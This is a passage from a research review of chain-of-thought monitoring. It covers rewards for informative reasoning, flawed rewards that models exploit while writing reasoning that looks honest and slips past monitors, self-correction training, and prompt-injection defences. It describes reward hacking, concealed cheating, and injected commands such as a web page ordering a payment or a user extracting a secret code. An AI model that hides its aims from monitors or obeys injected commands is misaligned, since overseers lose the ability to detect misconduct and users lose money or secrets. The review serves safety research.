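| Whether the code will cheat | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Both | 2 bits | 1 bit | 100% |

The second and third chains are equally informative about the output, but only the third helps the monitor. If an announcement of cheating appeared in 80% of the cases where the model cheated and in no others, the chain would carry about 0.61 bits of information on whether the model cheated, and the ideal monitor would be right 90% of the time.

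Even information about the right property may not improve accuracy if the property is rare. Suppose only 5% of attempts cheat, and a suspicious phrase appears in 40% of the cheating attempts and 5% of the honest ones. An attempt containing the phrase is a cheat about 30% of the time, so "honest" is still the best guess and accuracy stays at 95%. The phrase would still be very useful in a monitor that sends such cases for review.

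None of these quantities involves editing the chain. Anwar and colleagues note that a chain can be informative because the model needed it, because it explains a decision after the fact, or because it contains a draft of the output. In the triangle example, the information is zero because the model always gives the same answer, no matter how much that answer depends on the 13.

Real monitors can fall short of the ideal by failing to predict the output from the chain, or by failing to recognise the property even when they can see the output. The security judges had the second problem. The theory also assumes that the property depends only on the prompt and output. It therefore doesn't cover whether the patient's sex influenced a diagnosis, because identical diagnoses can have different causes.

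### Rewarding informative chains

Anwar and colleagues turned the information about the output into a training reward. The model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, and an attempt with chain z and output o earns

log p(o | z, x) − log(average of p(o | z′, x) over all 16 chains z′)

If an output is 80% likely after its own chain and 20% likely on average across the 16 chains, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. If every chain makes the output equally likely, the value is zero. The training program adjusts this value for output length, scales and caps it, and adds it to the task reward, without requiring anyone to label which outputs cheat.

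The information reward compares chains that the model wrote itself, whereas CSR breaks a chain and penalises the model for recovering. If the model corrects its own mistake and reaches the same number as in its other 15 attempts, the information reward is about zero, and the model still gets the full reward for a correct answer.

The method was tested on small Qwen models in three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, the model could write code that worked only on the tests it had seen. In the maths task, any negative answer counted as correct. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and any translation that compiled earned the reward, even if it was meaningless.

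With only the task reward, the maths and Lean models learned to write reasoning that looked honest while their outputs used the loophole. Monitor accuracy fell sharply, although nothing in training had penalised the models for revealing their plans. Adding a reward for reasoning that a monitor judged honest made the problem worse in all three tasks. When the researchers also added the information reward, cheating disappeared in coding, never became common in maths, and decreased in Lean, and monitor accuracy remained high.

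Some of that accuracy comes from the decline in cheating, since a monitor that labels every response honest scores well when there is no cheating. Ratings from 0 to 4 of how fully the chains covered the reasoning behind the answer give separate evidence. In coding, the rating was 0.81 with the task reward alone, 1.67 with the monitor's reward added, and 2.60 with the information reward added as well. In Lean, the corresponding ratings were 0.98, 0.97 and 2.47.

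In maths, however, the monitor's reward alone raised the rating from 2.13 to 3.27 even as monitor accuracy fell, so a chain can look complete and still mislead. In Lean, information about the output barely correlated with monitor accuracy. Because the reward uses the model's own probabilities, it favours chains that the model can use, which a monitor cannot always understand.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

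In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied the effect of flawed rewards more directly. They trained two copies of each of three models on the same prompts, one with a reward that matched the task and the other with a reward that favoured something else.

In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward went only to responses that exceeded it. In the second, the model scored pairs of responses that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward went to scores that favoured Google's Gemini over Claude. In the third, the flawed reward went to code that passed some tests and failed others. Such flawed rewards should be rare in practice, but they make it easy to tell whether the model has learned the wrong aim.

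The models trained on flawed rewards followed them 87% of the time on average, but a monitor flagged only 18% of those cases. Some models wrote about staying within the word limit and then produced three times as many words as it allowed. Others shortened their reasoning to phrases such as "Output code". A stronger monitor helped a little with length and coding but not with the bias towards Gemini, which the reasoning rarely mentioned. Average monitorability remained low even when the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, so reasoning can be hard to monitor without an open contradiction between prompt and reward.

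As a remedy, the researchers first show another language model a range of outputs with their rewards and ask it to describe what earns a high reward. They keep the description that most improves an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then restart training with that description in the prompt for half of the attempts, but update the model as if it had not been there. The model learns to state the aim in its chain of thought without the description.

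The table averages the three models' results. The monitoring score is the share of the badly rewarded model's chains that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of the correctly rewarded model's chains that it doesn't flag.

| Task | Followed the flawed reward, before | After | Monitoring score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Scoring responses | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
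| Coding | 62% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

The method made the aim much more visible in two tasks but mostly did not remove the behaviour. The result for the task of scoring responses is weak, since a monitor that flagged half of all chains at random would score 0.25. In that task, the actual monitor also flagged many chains from models trained on the correct reward.

Yan and Hewitt then gave the chains to the original, untrained models and had them write the outputs. In the word-limit task, chains from before and after the remedy led to excessive length about equally often. However, only the later chains made the reason clear to a monitor, because they included an explicit aim to exceed the limit. The earlier ones just listed a great many topics to cover.

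### Measuring whether a monitor sees an influence

A monitor may also need to know why a model gave an answer. OpenAI researchers have built evaluations of whether a chain of thought reveals this reason, the method used, or misconduct in the output. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's score for revealing the reason gives only an upper limit.

Suppose a hint raises the share of answers choosing option B from 20% to 50%. Then the hint must have caused at least 30 of every 50 B answers, or 60%. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 45% of B answers, OpenAI's method divides 45 by 60 and gives a score of 75%. This assumes that the hint caused every answer the monitor reported. But up to 40% of the B answers might have occurred without the hint. If the monitor's reports included all of those, it detected the hint's influence in only 5 of every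 60 answers that the hint caused, or about 8%.

OpenAI published equivalent limits in a research note in October 2026. The limits matter when researchers compare training methods. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, training raised a model's score by 12 points under the upper limit but lowered it by 6 under the lower one. Very low scores are easier to interpret because the true detection rate can't be higher than the score. The near-zero results for the patient's sex are therefore good evidence of a failure.

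*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found longer chains generally easier to monitor. However, when Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the smaller of two OpenAI models wrote slightly longer but less monitorable chains than the larger one.

The chain still reveals a lot that the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of cases where the chain acknowledged a misleading hint's influence, the answer did not. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint had an influence, neither the chain nor the answer acknowledged it.

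A model can also become easier to monitor without becoming harder to mislead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes training a model on maths problems so that only the tokens in its chain of thought contributed directly to its updates. When the researchers later added wrong hints, this model followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained model did. But the ordinarily trained model openly acknowledged the hints less often as training went on, while the model trained with the new method kept acknowledging them at a steady rate.

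### Bypass, error propagation and self-correction

An agent might read a web page containing a hidden command to send money. If the command causes the payment without changing the chain of thought, the reasoning looks like an ordinary research task and the monitor gets no warning. A bypass can also cause a false alarm, if the agent writes that it will make the payment but never does.

With error propagation, the agent writes in its chain that it will send the money because the page told it to, and then sends it. The monitor has the information it needs, and the system can block the payment if it holds each one until the monitor has read the chain, but a monitor that reads the chain an hour later can only report the loss. A wrong answer to a maths problem leaves more time, but the monitor must still recognise the bad step, which the security judges often could not do.

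When the agent self-corrects, it writes in its reasoning that the page contains a command the user never gave, then continues its research. The monitor detects the attack from this reasoning, and the user loses nothing even if the monitor is slow.

A score based only on whether the final behaviour was wrong would not capture this advantage. An agent that always corrects itself makes no improper payments, and neither does one that silently ignores every command, so their chains carry no information about whether such a payment will occur. To tell the two agents apart, researchers also need to check whether a monitor can detect the command from the chain.

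For a monitor, the decision to reject the command therefore has to determine what the agent does next, though not every step has to affect the answer. If the agent writes that it will ignore the command and then sends the money anyway, its reasoning falsely reassures the monitor.

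## Training models to use relevant text and discard the rest

Penalising a model when its answer stays the same after a reasoning step is corrupted teaches it to follow bad text as well as good. An obvious remedy is to also penalise it when irrelevant text changes its answer. Researchers have also rewarded models for correcting mistakes, quoting the right evidence and treating each passage according to its source. They usually measured robustness, but rarely tested whether a monitor could predict the model's behaviour better after training.

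### A two-sided objective

Suppose a chain r leads to an answer a. We make two altered copies, r_rel, in which a step that the answer needs has changed, and r_irr, in which the change has no bearing on the problem. Training could then maximise

[log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r_rel)] − |log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r_irr)|

The first part of the formula measures how far the answer's probability falls after the relevant edit, and the second subtracts any change in that probability after the irrelevant edit. The formula is only an illustration and has not been tested experimentally. CSR's loss resembles only the first part, and its paraphrase results concern reworded steps, not irrelevant ones.

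Suppose the answer's probability is 0.90 with the original chain, 0.20 after the relevant edit, and 0.85 after the irrelevant one. The first part is log(0.90/0.20), or about 1.50, and the second is log(0.90/0.85), or about 0.06. The score is the first minus the second, or about 1.45. A model scores zero if the answer's probability is the same after both edits, whether that is 0.20 or 0.85.

The first part can raise the total far more than the second. Lowering the 0.20 to 0.02 would add 2.30, while ignoring the irrelevant edit completely would add only 0.06. Without a cap on the first part, training would mostly push the model further from its original answer.

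The harder problem is that a step can be relevant and false. For example, if Jessie has 20 dollars and spends 8 on crayons, she has 12 left. If we change the 8 to 9 in both the question and the chain, the answer should change to 11. If we edit only the chain, so that it adds the 8 instead of subtracting it, the step is still relevant but the answer should stay at 12. The formula rewards a changed answer in both cases, so someone has to decide in advance which relevant edits should change the answer.

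Using only edits that also change the question would avoid rewarding errors, but the model could then read the 9 in the question and reach 11 without using its chain. Some steps also can't be checked against the question. For example, if an agent's chain records a price from a web page, whether its answer should follow that price depends on how trustworthy the page is.

### Training models to correct mistakes openly

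A reward of 1 for self-correction and 0 for bypass or error propagation would encourage a model to correct false steps openly. Existing methods train for something close to this.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from a correct partial solution followed by one wrong step. It pairs a continuation that addresses the error with one that carries on as though nothing were wrong, and trains the model to prefer the first. The loss is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

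−log σ(β(g₊ − g₋))

Here g₊ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the correction is under the trained model than under a frozen baseline model, and g₋ is the same quantity for the uncorrected continuation. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference between g₊ and g₋. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves that of the error, then with β at 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. Minimizing the loss teaches the model to prefer correcting an error to propagating it. But neither continuation in the pair is a bypass, so the loss doesn't compare open corrections with silent ones.

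*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi et al., 2026) describes GASP, a method that also trains models to repair damaged chains. GASP starts with a problem that the model solved in all four of its attempts, keeps up to three-quarters of a correct chain, and replaces roughly the next tenth with a plausible corruption. The same model writes the corruption and earns a reward if the corruption leads to a wrong answer. The model then continues from the damaged chain and earns a reward for a right answer, the outcome that CSR penalises.

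Recoveries were rare at first, so the reward had little to reinforce. The researchers therefore showed the model both the original and corrupted passages and had it write a repair. They then trained it to write that repair when it could see only the corrupted passage. The table shows GSM8K results in percent. The last two columns show how often a model fixed its own wrong answers when asked to revise them.

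| Model | Recovered from inserted errors, before | Final-answer reward only | With repairs | Fixed its own errors, before | With repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4 | 34.4 | 95.6 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3 | 36.7 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 40.5 | 98.2 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 98.7 | 4.2 | 10.7 |

Accuracy on undamaged problems also rose, by 4.5 to 11.6 points. But before training, the models recovered surprisingly rarely, given how often similar models recovered in the tests by Li and Goyal and by von Recum and colleagues. GPT-5 wrote the corruptions for the GASP test, and they may have been unusually misleading, so the gain might not be as large for other kinds of error.

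The last column better reflects ordinary use, and its results are much less impressive, in line with what Phan and colleagues found for errors models make on their own. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) tests recovery more realistically. It cuts off each model's own wrong solutions at various points and has the model continue, using only questions the model sometimes gets right.

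GASP's repairs are visible in the chain, so imitating them should encourage models to correct errors openly. However, silent and open recoveries earn the same final-answer reward, and the recovery score doesn't distinguish them. Li and colleagues didn't test a monitor, but they did test whether the models could find and explain the first error in a given maths solution. The success rate rose from 12–18% to 87–95%. A monitor needs this skill, but a model that has it may still write chains that are hard to monitor.

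To compare GASP with CSR, researchers would need a measure that counts self-correction as use of a reasoning step. If they counted only changed answers, GASP's models would appear to have almost no step dependence.

*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model only to reach the right final answer. A small, weak model writes wrong solutions, and the model in training has to continue from the opening part of one. The program shows it more of the wrong solution, up to half, when it recovers over 75% of the time, and less when it recovers less often. Qwen3-8B averaged 44.9% over five sets of reasoning problems with this method, compared with 43.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On household tasks in a text-based game, a different model's success rate in unfamiliar settings rose from 79.9% to 88.1%. The drawback was longer reasoning, with Qwen3-4B's responses averaging 1,843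 tokens during training instead of 974.

One published example shows how hard such recoveries are to label. The task is to add up all the possible enrolments of a school with between 150 and 200 students. The inserted text places 103 in this range and arrives at a total of 392. The trained model writes "Let's re-evaluate the problem step by step", starts again and reaches the correct total of 1,575, without ever identifying 392 as wrong. Judges might reasonably disagree about whether this is self-correction or bypass.

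In training, that disagreement would determine what the model learns. With the most lenient instructions that Jia and Mu gave their judge, 96% of the continuations without error propagation would earn the reward for self-correction, so training would do little to tethe model to mention the error. If the judge looked for telltale phrases instead, the model could earn the reward by writing "wait, that's wrong" after correct steps.

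Researchers can get round this for inserted errors, because they know which step they changed and what it was before. They could require the model to name the step and give the right value, check both with a program, and penalise it for "correcting" steps that nobody had altered. This is hard for models, because earlier findings cited by von Recum and colleagues show that they can fix an error once they know where it is but struggle to find the first one. GASP's results on finding errors suggest that training can help. The program can't check corrections of a model's own mistakes, though, because nobody has located those in advance.

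### Rewarding the right evidence

Irrelevant text does less harm if the model never starts reasoning from it. Lee and colleagues tried to achieve this with a rationale-aware reward (RARE). Their training questions come with a helpful hint, a distractor, both or neither. The model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A judge model compares that part with the known helpful passage and gives a reward of 1 or 0, in addition to the reward for a correct answer.

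On NoisyBench with hard negatives, Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 before training, 31.5 after training with the answer reward alone, and 33.4 with RARE added. Most of the gain therefore came from training on problems with distractors, and RARE added about two points. Adding RARE raised the score on one set of multi-document questions from 28.0 to 32.0 but lowered it on another from 22.4 to 20.5. For the larger Qwen3-30B, the three averages were 41.6, 42.3 and 44.4.

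RARE's effect on the reasoning chain may matter more. Lee and colleagues found that the share of chains in which the model was distracted fell steadily during training. This measure is close to u, the share of chains that treat a distractor as relevant. Lowering u makes the model more robust without requiring its answers to depend less on its steps.

They did not measure monitorability. A marked quotation should help a monitor by showing which passage the model is supposedly using. But the judge checks the quotation and the answer separately, so a model could quote the right passage and take its answer from somewhere else. Researchers could test for this by altering the quoted text and checking whether the answer changes to match. The reward also requires someone to identify the helpful passage beforehand, which is easy when researchers write the hints themselves and harder with ordinary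 documents.

### Fine-tuning on examples with distractors

Zhang and colleagues trained models to resist the hidden tasks that had misled them. They inserted problems and commands into varied prompts and had three strong reasoning models respond. A judge model separated the correct, undistracted responses from those that were wrong or distracted. The researchers dropped prompts that every model handled well, then filtered the rest for quality. This left about 5,100 good responses and 1,500 pairs of one good and one bad response.

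Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the good responses by minimising

−log p(good response | prompt with distractor)

The second stage applies the DPO loss to the pairs. The table shows percent accuracy on prompts with distractors, before training and after both stages. The figures for accuracy before training are derived from the changes that Zhang and colleagues report.

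| Model | Knowledge, before | After | Maths, before | After | Functions, before | After | Judging, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.7 | 60.6 | 42.8 | 89.1 | 31.1 | 46.4 | 3.1 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 57.8 | 28.3 | 76.0 | 31.5 | 51.1 | 5.8 | 57.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 7.2 | 55.1 | 37.5 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 23.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.2 | 39.0 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 19.9 | 22.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

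The gains were very large for the Qwen models on most tasks. The distilled Llama model gained much less, and it got slightly worse at judging which of two answers was better. Nearly all the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. DPO alone changed accuracy by −4.1 to +1.3 points.

Supervised fine-tuning worked far less well for Lee and colleagues. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on their own training data lowered its average with hard negatives from 24.6 to 16.7, which they attribute to the model forgetting some of what it had learned earlier. Zhang and colleagues may have got better results because they selected responses carefully. But their training prompts also used the same kinds of distractor as their tests, so the models may partly have learned to recognise a familiar attack.

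This evaluation did not measure monitorability either. Zhang and colleagues counted how often distracted models hid a distractor's influence from the final answer, but only in models without the defence. The way they selected fine-tuning examples might even have made attacks harder to detect. A model estimated what share of the sentences in each response added a correct step towards the answer, and a sentence pointing out a hidden command in the prompt adds no such step. The selection may therefore have favoured responses that ignored the attack without mentioning it. Such responses still give the user the right answer, but they contain no sign of the attack for a monitor to report.

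### Computing the answer from a graph

In DAGGER, the method that Al Nazi and colleagues propose alongside their Bengali problems, an ordinary program does the final calculation instead of the model. The model reads the problem and writes a graph in which each node holds a number or an operation, lists its input nodes, and has a flag marking whether it is a distractor. The program then starts at the node marked as the result and works back through its inputs to compute the answer.

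For the problem about Jessica's age, the graph would subtract 2 from 20 to get Claire's age, 18, and add 6 to get 24. The age of Claire's father would have its own node, flagged as a distractor and connected to nothing. If we change the 6 to 7, the program returns 25, but if we change only the father's age, it still returns 24. Once the graph exists, it meets the two-sided objective because the answer depends completely on the relevant steps and not at all on the irrelevant ones.

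If someone introduces a false step by changing the 6 to 16, however, the program returns 34, because it runs without access to the question. DAGGER therefore cannot correct errors after the graph is finished, and a distractor can still make the answer wrong if the model connects it to the result.

The graph format helped Gemma 3 12B even without extra training. When the model reasoned in ordinary text, adding distractors lowered its MSVAMP score from 72.3% to 48.7%. When it wrote graphs instead, its score fell from 74.2% to 61.1%. The scores without distractors are close enough for a fair comparison, and the smaller drop supports the view that having to decide what each number is for helps the model ignore some distractors.

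The researchers then fine-tuned the model on graphs written by GPT-4.1, keeping only those that produced the right answer. Next, they used reinforcement learning, giving the model half a point for a well-formed graph, half a point for one that runs, and a full point for the right answer. They added no distractors to the training problems. The trained model scored 78.8% on the original MSVAMP problems and 66.8% with distractors. Over all the problems, it averaged 69.4%, slightly below the reasoning model Qwen3-8B's 71.4%, but it wrote 359 tokens per problem compared with Qwen3-8B's 3,128.

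The distractor flags seem to help models ignore irrelevant text. In a comparison after fine-tuning alone, removing the flags lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy on problems with distractors from 65.4% to 60.4%, but barely changed its accuracy on the original problems. Model size also matters, since a trained model with 4 billion parameters still fell from 70.3% accuracy to 42.9% when distractors were added.

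A graph should be unusually easy to check, since any distractor that affected the answer has a visible path to the result, although Al Nazi and colleagues did not test a monitor. A monitor should follow the connections and not trust the flags, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the flags are accurate. The graph also shows which numbers the model connected but not why. The method is limited to problems with a definite calculation, so it doesn't cover proofs, geometry, or decisions such as whether an agent should obey an email.

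### Teaching models who wrote each passage

Whether to obey the email depends on who wrote it and what authority they have. An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources that tells a model which instruction to follow when two conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use OpenAI's order, which puts system messages first, then developers, users and tool outputs. They define the rule with sets. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions from source i. Going down the ranking,

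Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose a developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions by answering in French and leaving out the PIN. It ignores a request for the PIN itself, because no response could satisfy both the user and the developer.

If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains a command to send money, the rule, taken literally, would let that command through, because a model could do both. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, close this gap by also counting an action as a conflict when it goes beyond what a higher-ranked source has authorised.

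Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as never writing a certain word, so that failures would come from conflicting instructions rather than from the difficulty of the task. During training, a second model attacked it, testing and revising each attack before using it, and a program graded the responses. Average robustness over 16 evaluations rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness on OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%.

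People who could revise their attacks still sometimes succeeded. Their attacks worked on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained model, and 7.1% against the trained model with a second check on its responses. An automated attacker trained against the finished model also gradually became more successful, so the perfect score on fixed injections doesn't mean the model is immune.

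The training made the model slightly worse in everyday use. Its win rate in chat comparisons with OpenAI's o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Refusing too much was a bigger risk. The training data included harmless requests made to look like forbidden ones, and leaving these out raised average robustness to 95.7% but lowered helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. Guo and colleagues graded the model's responses but not its chains of thought, so their results don't show whether the model became easier to monitor.

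Their ranking also has no level for the model's own reasoning. It sets how the model should treat a command in a tool's output, but that helps against forged reasoning only if the model recognises the forgery as part of that output. One approach is to mark each token's source inside the model with an extra set of numbers, called a segment embedding. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combined this with training on five levels of authority. The embeddings mainly changed how readily the model refused, not how accurately it resolved conflicts.

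Repeating the labels in the text may not work either. Ye and colleagues found that the later a passage came in a long system prompt, the less strongly their probes classified it as system text, and adding more system tags made no difference. They suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents the source of a passage or only teaches it to recognise more attacks. The probes could also flag text whose apparent role doesn't match its label.

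*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models which process instructions and data in the same internal space, with no enforced separation, can't completely prevent prompt injection. Training alone therefore can't guarantee protection. The proof sets no minimum success rate for attacks, so a very low rate is still possible.

A model can also identify the sources correctly and then fail to act on its conclusion. Kariyappa and Suh used chains of thought to find where models went wrong when instructions conflicted. In some cases, the model missed an instruction or ranked the instructions wrongly. In others, it reasoned correctly but its response violated that reasoning, which was the main type of failure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in safety tests. For example, one model was instructed not to reveal the code "noragrets". When a user asked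 for the instructions as pseudocode, the model noted in its chain of thought that the response must not contain the code, but included it anyway.

Greater step dependence would have made the model more robust here, because the chain had already reached the right decision. It would also have made the chain a better guide for a monitor, which would have read that decision and raised no alarm. Kariyappa and Suh come closer to measuring monitorability than the other work on hierarchies, but they classified known failures and didn't test whether a monitor could predict a violation from the chain.

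They also found that models were much better at noticing violations than at avoiding them. In one test, the system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and a later message asked for French. The model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. When asked directly, it still detected both the conflict and the violation almost every time.

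Kariyappa and Suh therefore had models check their own work. In one version, a parallel copy of the model looks for conflicts in the input while the main copy starts to respond. In the other, the model reviews its draft and rewrites it if it finds a violation. Across three models, the better version removed 81–99% of the violations in tests of rule-following. Against GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% for fixed attacks but only 45% for attacks that adapted to the defence. Unlike checking the input, reviewing the draft can catch a response that contradicts sound reasoning, but it delays every answer, including harmless ones.
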